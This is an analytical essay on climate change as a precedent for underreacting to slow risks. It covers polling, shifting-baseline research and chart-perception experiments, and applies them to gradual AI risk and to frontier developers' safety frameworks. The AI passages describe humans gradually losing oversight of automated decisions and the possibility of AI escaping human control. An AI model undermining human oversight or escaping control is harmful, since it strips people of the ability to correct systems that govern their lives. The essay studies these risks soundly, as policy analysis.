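# Climate change as a precedent for underreacting to slow catastrophic risks, and how far it applies to AI

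## The climate warnings and the response to them

Climate change, the long-term warming caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, is probably the best-documented modern case of a slow-onset catastrophic risk, one whose harm builds up over years or decades and may end in very large or irreversible loss. Scientists described it in a report to the US president in 1965, but sixty years later the world's emissions were still at about their highest level ever. Psychologists, prominent among them Elke Weber, then at Columbia University, have attributed much of the weak response to the way people perceive harms that are gradual, statistical and far off. More recently, people who worry about artificial intelligence have cited climate change as a precedent. They reason that if the public and its governments could fail to act on such good warnings for so long, the same may happen with AI harms that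 build up slowly.

The argument leans on a historical record, and the record is more mixed than the one-line version of it.

### The warnings

In November 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee gave Lyndon Johnson a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. An appendix by a group under the oceanographer Roger Revelle estimated that atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise by close to 25% by 2000, which might change the climate measurably, perhaps markedly. The only remedy the group discussed was spreading reflective particles over the ocean to reflect more sunlight back into space, and it did not propose burning less fuel.

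*Public Understanding of Climate Change in the United States* (Weber and Stern, 2011) reports that the carbon dioxide level recorded at an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii rose from 315 parts per million in 1959 to 335 by the end of the 1970s. Ice cores going back 420,000 years show no more than 300. In 1979 a National Research Council group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause a warming of about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Council reported that the group had found no reason to doubt that the climate would change, or to believe that the changes would be negligible.

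James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee in June 1988 that global warming had already begun. He put the probability of a warming that large occurring by chance at about 1%, and he attributed it with high confidence to the greenhouse effect.

Two years later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments had set up in 1988 to assess the science, published its first report. The panel was more cautious than Hansen about detection, and thought observations were unlikely to prove an enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. But it warned plainly that with business as usual the planet would warm by about 0.3°C per decade, and that the world would have to cut emissions of carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases by more than 60% immediately to hold their concentrations at 1990 levels.

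The length of the delay depends on which warning one counts from. Revelle's group said "may" and did not ask anyone to give anything up, so a government that responded in 1965 with more research was not obviously underreacting. By 1979 the physics and the rough size of the effect had been set out. An intergovernmental body first put a number on the emissions cuts in 1990. The US Congress's response up to then, according to Weber and Stern, was to order a coordinated national policy proposal and diplomatic efforts in 1987 and to set up a national research programme in 1990.

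### Concern, priority and action

The response to these warnings has three parts, which have not changed together. *Concern* is how worried people say they are, *priority* is where they rank climate change against other issues, and *action* is policy and, ultimately, emissions.

Of the public's responses to climate change, concern has the longest polling record. Since 1989, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much they personally worry about various environmental problems (Gallup 2025 gives the full results up to that year). In May 1989, 35% worried "a great deal" about the greenhouse effect or global warming. The share fell to 24% in 1997, rose to 40% in 2000, fell to 25% in 2011 and peaked at 46% in 2020. In March 2026 it was 44%, nine points higher than in 1989, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* describes this as among the highest readings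 in the trend. Small changes mean little, because each poll covers about a thousand people, with a margin of error of four points, and Gallup has changed the wording, dropping "greenhouse effect" in 2009 and introducing "climate change" after 2014.

That rise looks both better and worse when compared with the other items on Gallup's list. The 2026 figures for water and air come from UPI (2026).

| Worry "a great deal" about | 1989 | 2000 | 2011 | 2020 | 2026 |
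|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution of rivers, lakes and reservoirs | 72% | 66% | 46% | 55% | 50% |
| Air pollution | 63% | 59% | 36% | 48% | 40% |
| Global warming or climate change | 35% | 40% | 25% | 46% | 44% |

In 1989 twice as many Americans worried a great deal about dirty rivers as about the climate. Most of that difference has gone, chiefly because people came to worry less about rivers. (In the 2026 poll the environmental impact of AI data centres, a problem few would have put on such a list five years ago, drew 46%, level with climate once the margin of error comes in.)

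The average also combines Democrats and Republicans, whose views have diverged. The share of Democrats who worry a great deal rose from an average of 49% between 2009 and 2016 to an average of 69% since. Over the same periods, the Republican average fell from 15% to 11%, with a new low of 6% in 2026. Among all Americans, the share who do not worry at all rose from 12% in 1989 to 23% in 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 7% to almost zero.

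The American series is used here because it is long, but the United States is not typical. Weber and Stern report that when Gallup asked in 2007 and 2008 whether human activity was causing the warming, 49% of Americans said yes, about the same as in Britain. The figure was 91% in Japan and 81% in Argentina.

Far fewer Americans name climate as their top issue than worry about it. In February 2026 the firm RMG Research asked 2,000 registered voters to say in their own words what the most important political issue was. Only 1% named climate, compared with 29% for the economy and 17% for immigration, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026). But this question allowed only one answer, and an issue can matter to many people without being first for any of them. When the health-research advocacy group Research!America let people choose three issues from a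 list, 26.4% chose climate change in 2024 and 14.5% in 2026 (*In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*). Part of that fall may be an artefact, since "political conflict" went from 27.2% to exactly zero between the same two polls, which suggests that the list had changed. Gallup's measure of concern rose slightly over those two years, from 42% to 44%, so people seem to have kept worrying about the climate while other issues moved ahead of it. Health care costs may be one of those issues. Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) found that 73% of adults call the affordability of health care a very big problem for the country.

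Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C, and if possible to 1.5°C. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' promises with that aim in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The October 2026 edition puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights other gases by their warming effect. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a news account of the report, gives average growth rates of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. Compounded, those rates put emissions more than 50% above their level in 1990, the year of the first IPCC report.

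UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the projection falls to 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges in full, and to about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C so far.

When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the planet was on course for around 4°C of warming, according to the newspaper Dawn, so a projection of 2.8°C is a considerable improvement. But UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* had put warming under full pledges at 2.3–2.5°C, and the new figure is higher. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the increase to the withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement and an upward revision of past emissions.

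The United States also has the clearest gap between concern and action. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, and its federal government was undoing climate policy while public worry was near a record high. Gallup suspects that people may be worrying more partly because they see the policies being undone. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a mid-March 2026 Pew poll of 3,524 adults in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal climate policy, so a government would have little common ground to work with.

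### Underreaction needs a benchmark

Underreaction means less concern or action than the available evidence warranted. Unless someone specifies how much was warranted, a claim of underreaction can't be disproved, because any amount of concern looks too small to a person who worries more, and hindsight makes every early warning look decisive.

UNEP estimates that the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to have a roughly even chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100. Countries' pledges, even if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11–15%, about a quarter to a third of what is needed.

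The size of the emissions gap depends on the pathway used to measure it. UNEP's summary, reprinted in the blog Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the shortfall in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year for the pathway just described and 6 billion for one that only stays below 2°C. Against the 1.5°C scenario in the previous year's report, it would have been 25 billion. That scenario assumed that cuts would begin in 2020. When they didn't, UNEP replaced it with one that starts in 2025, which made the official gap smaller without any cut in emissions. The gap between pledges and current policies also appears to have narrowed largely because UNEP excluded the American pledge from the calculation.

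The pledges fall short on all three measures, so it seems safe to conclude that governments have done too little, even if estimates of the shortfall vary by a factor of four. All three measures take the Paris goals as given. Those goals are a fair standard for judging governments, which chose them, though an economist weighing the cost of faster cuts against the damage avoided might choose a different one.

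The case that people worry too little about climate change is weaker than the case that governments do too little. No scientific body has said what share of citizens ought to worry a great deal. The public is usually compared with climate scientists, and it does lag behind: in a 2009 Pew poll that Weber and Stern cite, 84% of scientists and 49% of other Americans said that human activity was warming the earth. But the poll compares beliefs about the cause of warming, and a person can hold that belief without worrying. Yet the psychologists set out to explain why people worry so little.

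### Feeling and analysis

Weber's explanation builds on the idea that people process risk in two ways, by feeling and by analysis. Feeling is fast and automatic. It works through association and similarity and turns signs of danger into fear or dread, so a person who falls ill after a meal comes to dislike that food without reasoning about it. It depends on experience. Analysis applies rules such as those of probability and logic. It is slow and takes conscious effort, and people have to learn the rules and notice when a situation calls for them. Both processes normally run at once and affect each other. When they disagree, people usually follow the feeling, as in a phobia, where someone avoids a thing despite knowing that avoiding it is pointless. On this view, climate change is the reverse of a phobia, because people can work out that the danger is serious but do not feel alarmed.

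On this basis Weber, in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), makes three claims:

1. Feelings such as fear and worry are what move people to act against a risk, much more than analysis does.
2. People come to feel at risk by two routes. Living through bad outcomes, usually more than once, is the effective one. Reading or hearing a statistical summary from experts is the weaker one.
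3. The strength of the feeling often has little to do with how likely or how large the harm is. It follows other features of the hazard, such as whether it seems uncontrollable and catastrophic, to which evolution has made people sensitive.

Together, the claims predict that a gradual danger most people know only from experts will not alarm them, so they will give it little attention or money. Much of Weber's evidence came from other fields, including card-drawing experiments and the habits of farmers and radiologists, so applying it to climate is partly an extrapolation.

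The polls give it some support. In 2026, 61% of Americans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, but only 45% expected it to seriously threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime. Weber also expected the problem to correct itself eventually, though perhaps too late, as people experienced the consequences themselves. Worry has risen since she wrote, but only from 36% in March 2006 to 44% after twenty more years of warming.

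The three claims do not predict the split between parties. Republicans and Democrats presumably have much the same capacity for feeling and analysis, and they live through similar summers, but Democrats are about as worried as they have ever been while Republicans have nearly stopped worrying. Weber and Stern allowed for this in 2011 by adding a social cause, a struggle over how to frame the issue in which a well-funded campaign against the scientific consensus had some success. Weber had already acknowledged that worry may be necessary for action but not sufficient.

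### The comparison with AI

Climate change most closely resembles gradual AI risk, which is serious harm that builds up through many small changes, none of them a catastrophe by itself. It is less like sudden AI risk, which is serious harm that arrives in one abrupt event, such as a system escaping human control and doing great damage within days.

An office that decides on disability benefits might start by letting an AI system sort applications by urgency. A year later, the system drafts the decisions, and clerks read each one before signing it. Then the clerks read only one in ten. New clerks arrive who have never decided a case unaided, and the older ones retire. Every step shortens the queue, and hardly anyone can point to a person it harmed. At some point, nobody in the office can tell a bad decision from a good one or take the work back. If courts, banks and ministries have done the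 same, people have lost control of a large part of what governs their lives. Several writers have developed longer scenarios of this kind.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, makes the fullest case for applying lessons from climate change to AI. Newman argues that in both cases many different harms come through a single channel, greenhouse gases in one and growing AI capability in the other. For most of these harms he sees no safe threshold, and each increment makes things a little worse. The one big exception he allows is the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point is.

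Newman sees the response to climate change as evidence that patience works. Campaigners spent decades building organisations and ties to politicians, so the groundwork for policy was in place when solar panels and batteries became cheap. He wants people concerned about AI to take the same long-term approach, with hopeful messages and early victories, even small ones. The fall in projected warming since 2015 supports his view, but UNEP now says that decades of insufficient action have lost the world its chance to stay at 1.5°C. Patience is therefore good advice for AI only if, as he assumes, the worst risks leave time for it. He concedes that AI will probably move faster than the climate, possibly much faster, and that its risks are harder to measure. But he thinks the cost of safety measures is trivial compared with that of rebuilding the world's energy system, and he notes that many AI developers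 admit the danger, whereas few people in the fossil fuel industry did so for much of the climate movement's history.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history in an October 2023 interview with the *Guardian*, saying that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate and must not repeat that delay with AI. He suggested a body modelled on the IPCC as one place to start. Some writers with a background in climate governance similarly argue that it is too late to begin once harm is undeniable, and that the quick 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer shows governments can act sooner.

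Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, told Reuters that May that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. He said we know that we need to stop burning carbon to address climate change, but it is not at all clear what to do about AI.

Others reject the comparison outright, mostly in online debates about how to explain AI risk to the public. They argue that it understates what AI could do, because climate change may be a catastrophe but will not kill everyone. Newman grants this difference and draws the comparison anyway. They also object that climate is a partisan cause in the United States, so a listener on the right who hears "AI risk is like climate change" may oppose both. Gallup's figure of 6% among Republicans suggests they have a point, but a comparison that persuades poorly can still correctly describe how people respond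 to slow harm. Critics who raise this second objection often prefer to compare AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory to study them.

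## Gradual change and the shifting sense of what is normal

According to Weber, living through a danger makes people worry about it, yet decades of warming have raised Americans' worry only modestly. One proposed reason is that people compare this summer with the last few, and rarely with the summers of their childhood.

A shifting baseline is the tendency to judge present conditions against recent years rather than a fixed earlier period. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described it in 1995, arguing that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks of its early career as the natural state, so the profession lost sight of how far the stocks had fallen. The popular version is the false story of a frog that boils in slowly heating water because it never notices the change. A healthy frog tries to get out once the water becomes uncomfortably warm. In *Rapidly declining remarkability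 of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) call the story apocryphal but use it to name what they found in people.

A shifting baseline is easily confused with adaptation, because people complain less in both cases. Suppose a town gets hotter, and its residents buy air conditioners and stop working at noon. After a few years they will complain less about the heat because it hurts them less, which is adaptation. If only their baseline had shifted, the heat would hurt them as much as before, but it would no longer surprise them or seem worth mentioning. Telling the two apart requires measuring how much people notice the heat separately from how much it hurts them.

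### Two billion tweets

Moore and colleagues got both measures from Twitter. They collected the 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted with a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a tweet as being about the weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand. They used the number of weather tweets in a county each week to measure how remarkable people there found the temperature.

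The researchers compared counties, because three years of tweets are too few to show anyone's sense of normal changing over decades. For each county and each week of the year, they used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a reference. Since then, some counties have become much warmer in, say, the third week of March, while others have barely changed and a few have cooled. When two counties are equally far from their reference temperatures this March, their residents should tweet about the weather equally often if people's sense of normal is fixed. If it shifts, residents of the county that has already had several such Marches should tweet less.

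To measure how fast people's sense of normal shifts, they used a distributed lag model, a regression in which the number of weather tweets depends on this year's departure from the reference temperature and, separately, on the departures in the same week of each of the previous fifteen years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, the season in each state, and lasting differences between counties. When an earlier year's effect has the opposite sign to this year's, past exposure is reducing people's surprise.

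The researchers ran the model separately on the coldest and hottest quarters of the data, keeping only humid places in the hot part. In the cold part, people at first commented more than usual on a week 3°C below the reference, but they stopped doing so once their county had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. The weather of two to eight years earlier accounted for this decline, and years two to four mattered most. Unseasonable warmth in cold weeks at first reduced comment, and that reduction also faded as the warmth recurred. Hot, humid weeks seemed to become unremarkable even faster, but that estimate is less precise, and when the researchers included dry places, the effect shrank and its error bars became large. The best evidence therefore comes from cold weather, which makes it somewhat weaker support for a theory of how people experience global warming.

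To measure the harm, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using two programs that subtract negative language from positive. Cold spells in cold weeks and hot spells in humid weeks made people's language more negative, and still did after five to ten years of the same conditions, long after people had stopped remarking on them. They conclude that people's expectations had changed but that people had adapted very little. I would not conclude from this that people never adapt, since mood on Twitter is one kind of harm, and a city's new air conditioners might save lives without improving mood.

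Moore and colleagues then turned the results into a formula for the temperature that people expect in year *y*:

normal(*y*) = w₂T(*y*−2) + w₃T(*y*−3) + … + w₈T(*y*−8)

T is the temperature in a given year. The weights w add up to one, and each reflects how strongly that year's weather cancelled the surprise in the cold sample. The researchers applied the formula to 40 climate simulations of the United States up to 2100 under RCP 8.5, a scenario of very high emissions. The warming is very large relative to the 1981–2010 average, but it stays only slightly above zero for the whole century relative to the moving baseline, and in 26% of years the weather is cooler than people would by then expect. The scenario includes temperatures outside the range of the Twitter data, and the researchers acknowledge that people may react differently to those.

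A tweet about the weather shows that someone found the temperature worth mentioning, not that they were thinking about climate change, let alone worried about it. People can stop remarking on warm winters while growing more worried about the climate, and many Americans seem to have done so, since Gallup's measure of worry is near its record high. So a shifting baseline can't fully explain how worried people are. The tweets support the narrower claim that rising local temperatures will not by themselves keep increasing concern.

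Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change across counties was correlated with recent temperatures measured against a moving baseline, even after controlling for total warming since the 1980s. They call this an initial result. The data are for counties, and because people move, some residents did not experience their county's past weather. The study also covers only average temperatures, and people may find floods, fires and storms much harder to get used to.

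### When a moving baseline hides a trend

Under this formula, if temperature rises by the same amount every year, the baseline rises just as fast, a fixed distance behind. People then perceive a constant amount of warming, equal to the yearly rise multiplied by the average age of the years they compare with.

In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of 0.03°C a year under business as usual. At that rate, with an average lag of five years, the perceived anomaly is 0.15°C in year ten and still 0.15°C in year fifty, when the anomaly against a fixed baseline has reached 1.5°C. Ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides a difference of 0.15°C. Five years is the midpoint of two and eight, but the actual weights favour recent years, so the true lag is probably shorter.

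Some estimates suggest that AI capabilities double about every four months. A quantity growing at that pace increases 64-fold in two years. The most recent year in the baseline is two years old, so the present level is always at least 64 times anything that counts as normal, and ordinary variation could not hide the difference. If people underreact to growth of this kind, there must be another reason. They may get used to the growth itself and come to expect a startling new system every few months. The formula can't represent this because it contains only levels.

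Fast growth also stops being noticeable some time after it ends. If something jumps to a new level and stays there, then under the formula people find it fully abnormal for the first two years, less so each year after that, and normal by the eighth year, whatever the size of the jump. An AI system that did great but bearable damage could therefore come to seem normal within a decade, even if everyone had noticed its arrival.

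### Growing used to AI

AI capabilities may grow quickly while the things that depend on them change slowly, such as the share of firms that use AI for important decisions or the share of AI advice that people accept without checking. Suppose that in the benefits office described earlier, the share of decisions that no clerk reads rises from zero by four percentage points a year. After twenty years, 80% of decisions go unread, but anyone who compares the office with how it worked five years earlier never sees a change of more than 20 points.

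Twenty points is a large change, though, and it would be easier to see than a warming trend. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that a small trend is hard to detect, but the share of unread decisions would rise fairly smoothly, and anyone who plotted it would see the trend at once. The danger is that nobody in the office plots it. Staff turnover makes this worse, because a clerk who arrives in year fifteen has no memory of reading every file. This is Pauly's version of the shifting baseline, which occurs even if nobody forgets anything, because people with shorter memories replace those who leave.

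There is also reason to expect people to notice more, because change within any one office comes in steps, such as the day the software starts drafting letters. Staff may object to each step. The change looks gradual only when added up across thousands of offices, and few people ever see that total.

All of this applies a finding about weather to AI by analogy. Moore and colleagues did not study AI, and their data do not show that people get used to it at the same speed, or at all. A direct test would need equivalents of their two measures: how often an AI system makes mistakes and how often people complain about them. If complaints fell while the error rate held steady, people would have become used to the errors, but if both fell, the system would have improved.

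AI developers' own risk assessments offer a clearer example, although it concerns companies and not the public. Developers often judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers are inconsistent about stating which one they use. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

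Small increases in AI risk add up as small changes in the weather do, except that they compound. If a company accepts any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and each new model becomes part of the baseline, the risk can double in fifteen releases without anyone breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about exponential growth. Its greatest concern is models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw them afterwards.

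*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly referred to competitors' models as a baseline. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to relax its protections if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable ones, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

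The reasoning has some merit, because if a dangerous model is already on the market without safeguards, safeguards on a second one may protect hardly anybody. But Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unprotected model adds to them. They also doubt that a company can judge a rival's model accurately from outside, and find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor has killed more people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if companies also count the risk they expect from rivals' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

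Williams and colleagues call the slow version of this erosion a "boiling frog" effect. Unlike the one on Twitter, it doesn't require anyone to forget anything, because the moving baseline is a written rule. A company could replace it with a fixed baseline by naming a year.

### Temperature charts and ice charts

For the public, the obvious remedy is to remind people what the distant past was like. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested which kind of chart does this best. The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, where residents used to skate. Liu, then a student at the university there, found that the lake had not frozen over for several years, and that people who barely noticed the warming felt the loss of the ice.

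The researchers recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake. Half saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a chart showing only whether the lake froze in each of those winters. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 among people who saw the ice chart and 6.6 among those who saw the temperature chart. The ice group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. Adding a trendline to the temperature chart did not remove the difference in perceived impact.

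The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54, which agrees with those averages. SciComm Bites' summary of the article, *Graphs that make the frog jump*, gives the same ratings. The effect is moderate, and a rating of 6.6 out of 10 does not indicate apathy. Both charts place 1939 next to 2019, which gives viewers the fixed baseline that people on Twitter lacked.

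In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked about 400 people whether the data contained a point of sudden change. Of those shown the ice chart, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those shown the temperature chart. Neither series had such a point, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the impact of climate change higher.

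To explain the illusion, the researchers built a Bayesian model, which weighs each possible explanation by how well it fits the data. The model starts from the assumption that the series has one break and works out the probability that the break came in each year:

P(break in year *i* | data) ∝ P(data | break in year *i*) × P(break in year *i*)

The last term is the same for every year, so only the fit matters. For temperatures, the model treats the winters before and after the break as draws from two bell curves with different averages and the same spread. If the spread is wide, a mild winter early in a slow drift can pass for ordinary variation, so many different break years fit about equally well. For ice, the model treats each winter as the toss of a weighted coin, with one weight before the break and another after it. A coin has no separate spread to account for the drift, so when mostly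 frozen winters are followed by mostly open water, only a few break years fit well. When the researchers set the temperature spread far below its true value, the model began to pick out particular years for temperatures too.

This explains why people agree more about where the break is in an ice chart, but it doesn't explain as well why they think there is a break at all, because the model always includes a break and can't represent gradual change.

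The comparison may also have favoured the ice chart. Liu and colleagues gave both charts in each pair the same correlation with time. But reducing temperatures to "froze" or "did not freeze" discards information, and for a lake that freezes in about half of all winters this typically weakens the correlation by a fifth. An ice record with a correlation of 0.47 would therefore usually come from a town whose temperatures had a correlation of about 0.59, so viewers who inferred more warming from the ice may have been partly right. A third experiment used records from five real lakes, and the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7, but the researchers had chosen the lakes whose freezing records showed the strongest trends.

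### Whether the illusion misleads

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told the magazine Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." In his view, both charts show the same warming. Lewandowsky and Whitmarsh (2018), in *Climate communication for biologists*, regard a climate image as legitimate if it captures a long-term trend, as photographs of a retreating glacier do, and as misleading if it doesn't. The ice chart would pass this test. The paper's example of a misleading image is the snowball that Senator James Inhofe brought to the Senate floor in 2015 to cast doubt on global warming.

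Still, although the chart informs people about the ice, it misleads many of them into believing that the town's climate jumped in 1985. That belief could even reassure them, since a climate that jumped once may have settled down afterwards. We can't tell from the ratings whether the chart improves people's judgement overall, because nobody knows the correct score for the impact of climate change on an imaginary town.

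*Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether another striking display, climate stripes, helps people judge how much the world has warmed. Climate stripes are rows of coloured bars, one for each year, that run from blue for cold to red for hot, usually without labels. The researchers asked 315 people in Britain how much the world had warmed since 1850. The average answer was 6.8°C, while the true figure is a little over 1°C. Among people who had never seen the stripes before, those who saw them in the study answered 7.5°C and those who did not answered 5.9°C, so the stripes made the overestimate larger. They did not make people see climate change as more dangerous. In a second study, people gave more accurate answers when the stripes were labelled with dates and temperatures.

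The stripes study shows that a vivid display can leave people less accurate and no more concerned, but it did not test yes-or-no charts, since the stripes use many shades. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone acted differently after seeing the ice, and *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their account of the project, leaves that to future work.

The best defence of the ice chart is that freezing matters in itself. Ice either bears a skater or it doesn't, and a small change in average temperature does not convey what a town loses when its ice is gone. This defence does not apply to an arbitrary threshold. In a follow-up with 200 people, Liu and colleagues relabelled the same data as winters above or below 29°F. When the trend was clear, people rated the impact about as high as they did with the freezing labels. This suggests that someone could make a gradual change look sudden by choosing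 an arbitrary threshold.

### Capability thresholds as a freezing point

AI developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. One example is the point at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. In principle, a threshold turns a gradual rise in test scores into an event that a newspaper can report, much as the ice chart does with winter temperatures.

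Anyone in Princeton can see whether the lake has frozen, but it is harder to tell whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues cite this as evidence that a company struggles to assess even its own models. The public mostly has to rely on the developer to report that a model has crossed a threshold.

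The thresholds in AI developers' safety policies can also move. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies differ substantially and that developers intend to update them periodically. Some thresholds move even if nobody edits the text. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Once a rival's model made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's could be just as capable and stay below the critical threshold. Microsoft's framework rated capabilities from low to critical risk, but also took account of what existing tools and openly available models could already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for not basing its "acceptable level" of risk on any risk modelling.

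The ice chart works because it repeats the same observation over eighty winters, so viewers see frozen years give way to open water. Even a fixed and well-measured capability threshold would be crossed only once. Every later model would also be past it, so the threshold would show no further change. By the formula from the tweets, people would regard the new situation as normal within eight years.

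For gradual AI risk, a closer match to the ice record would be a simple test, repeated and published every year. The benefits office could switch its system off for one week each January and record whether the clerks managed to clear the queue without it. If the answer changed from yes to no over the years, even a clerk who had started the month before could see the change in the record, because the test would be the same in the twentieth year as in the first.

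## Risks known from experience and risks known from statistics

A shifting baseline can dull people's response only to things they have lived through. Most of the harm that climate scientists warn of has not happened yet or has happened to someone else, so people learn about it from experts and newspapers. Weber argues that learning about a risk second-hand makes people feel less at risk than experiencing it does. The evidence for a difference between the two comes mostly from experiments with small gambles.

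In a decision from experience, a person chooses on the basis of outcomes met with one after another. In a decision from description, the person reads or hears what the possible outcomes are and how probable each one is. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Weber reports that a growing number of them then refuse it. Doctors know the same figures, but they also remember thousands of children who had no reaction at all, and they tend to be firmly in favour. (Doctors also have the public's health to think about, as Weber acknowledges, while parents are thinking of one child.)

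### Two decks of cards

In 2004 Weber, Shafir and Blais published two experiments that compare decisions based on experience with decisions based on statistics. In the first, 110 students at Ohio State University each got two decks of fifty cards, without knowing what the cards paid. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other deck, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing. The students turned over cards from either deck, putting each one back, until they felt ready to choose a deck for a draw that might pay real money. They turned over about 20 cards on average, and only 24% then chose the deck with the sure $9. In the second experiment, 55 other students saw pie charts of the same two decks, and 72% chose the sure $9.

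Both decks are worth $9 a card on average, so neither choice is a mistake. But the students who sampled cards often didn't know that the second deck was risky. Someone who draws ten cards from it has a 35% chance of never seeing a zero. After drawing ten tens from that deck and ten nines from the other, they would think the second deck was clearly better.

| Sure payment | Gamble | Chose the sure payment after sampling | Chose it after seeing the odds |
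|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

In the first two rows, the students who sampled gave the rare outcome too little weight, whether it was a disappointment or a prize. The other rows are harder to explain. An even chance isn't rare, but the two groups still differ by 34 points in the third row, too much to be luck, and hardly at all in the last. Something besides rarity must separate experience from description, but we can't tell from these experiments what it is. Weber and colleagues designed them to find out whether people judge a gamble's risk relative to its average payoff, as foraging bees seem to do.

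*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, reports a similar comparison with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the gambles, and the other half clicked on two unlabelled buttons to sample the outcomes of each. One of the six problems resembles a decision about climate policy because it sets a small certain loss against a rare large one. The choice was between losing 3 points for sure and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

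The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. The students who sampled stopped after a median of 15 clicks, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. In the problem with the large loss, all twelve students who saw fewer losses than expected gambled, compared with six of the thirteen others. Recent clicks also had more influence, as the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half predicted only 59%.

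These results don't quite fit Weber's claim that reading about a risk causes less concern than experiencing it. In the Haifa problem and the vaccine example, the people who read the odds were more cautious, and an uneventful run of experience made people careless. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that people who have not yet experienced a rare disaster will worry about it too little. They don't show that statistics leave people unmoved. To show that, Weber needs a different argument, about which kinds of hazard frighten people.

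### How much of the gap is bad luck in sampling

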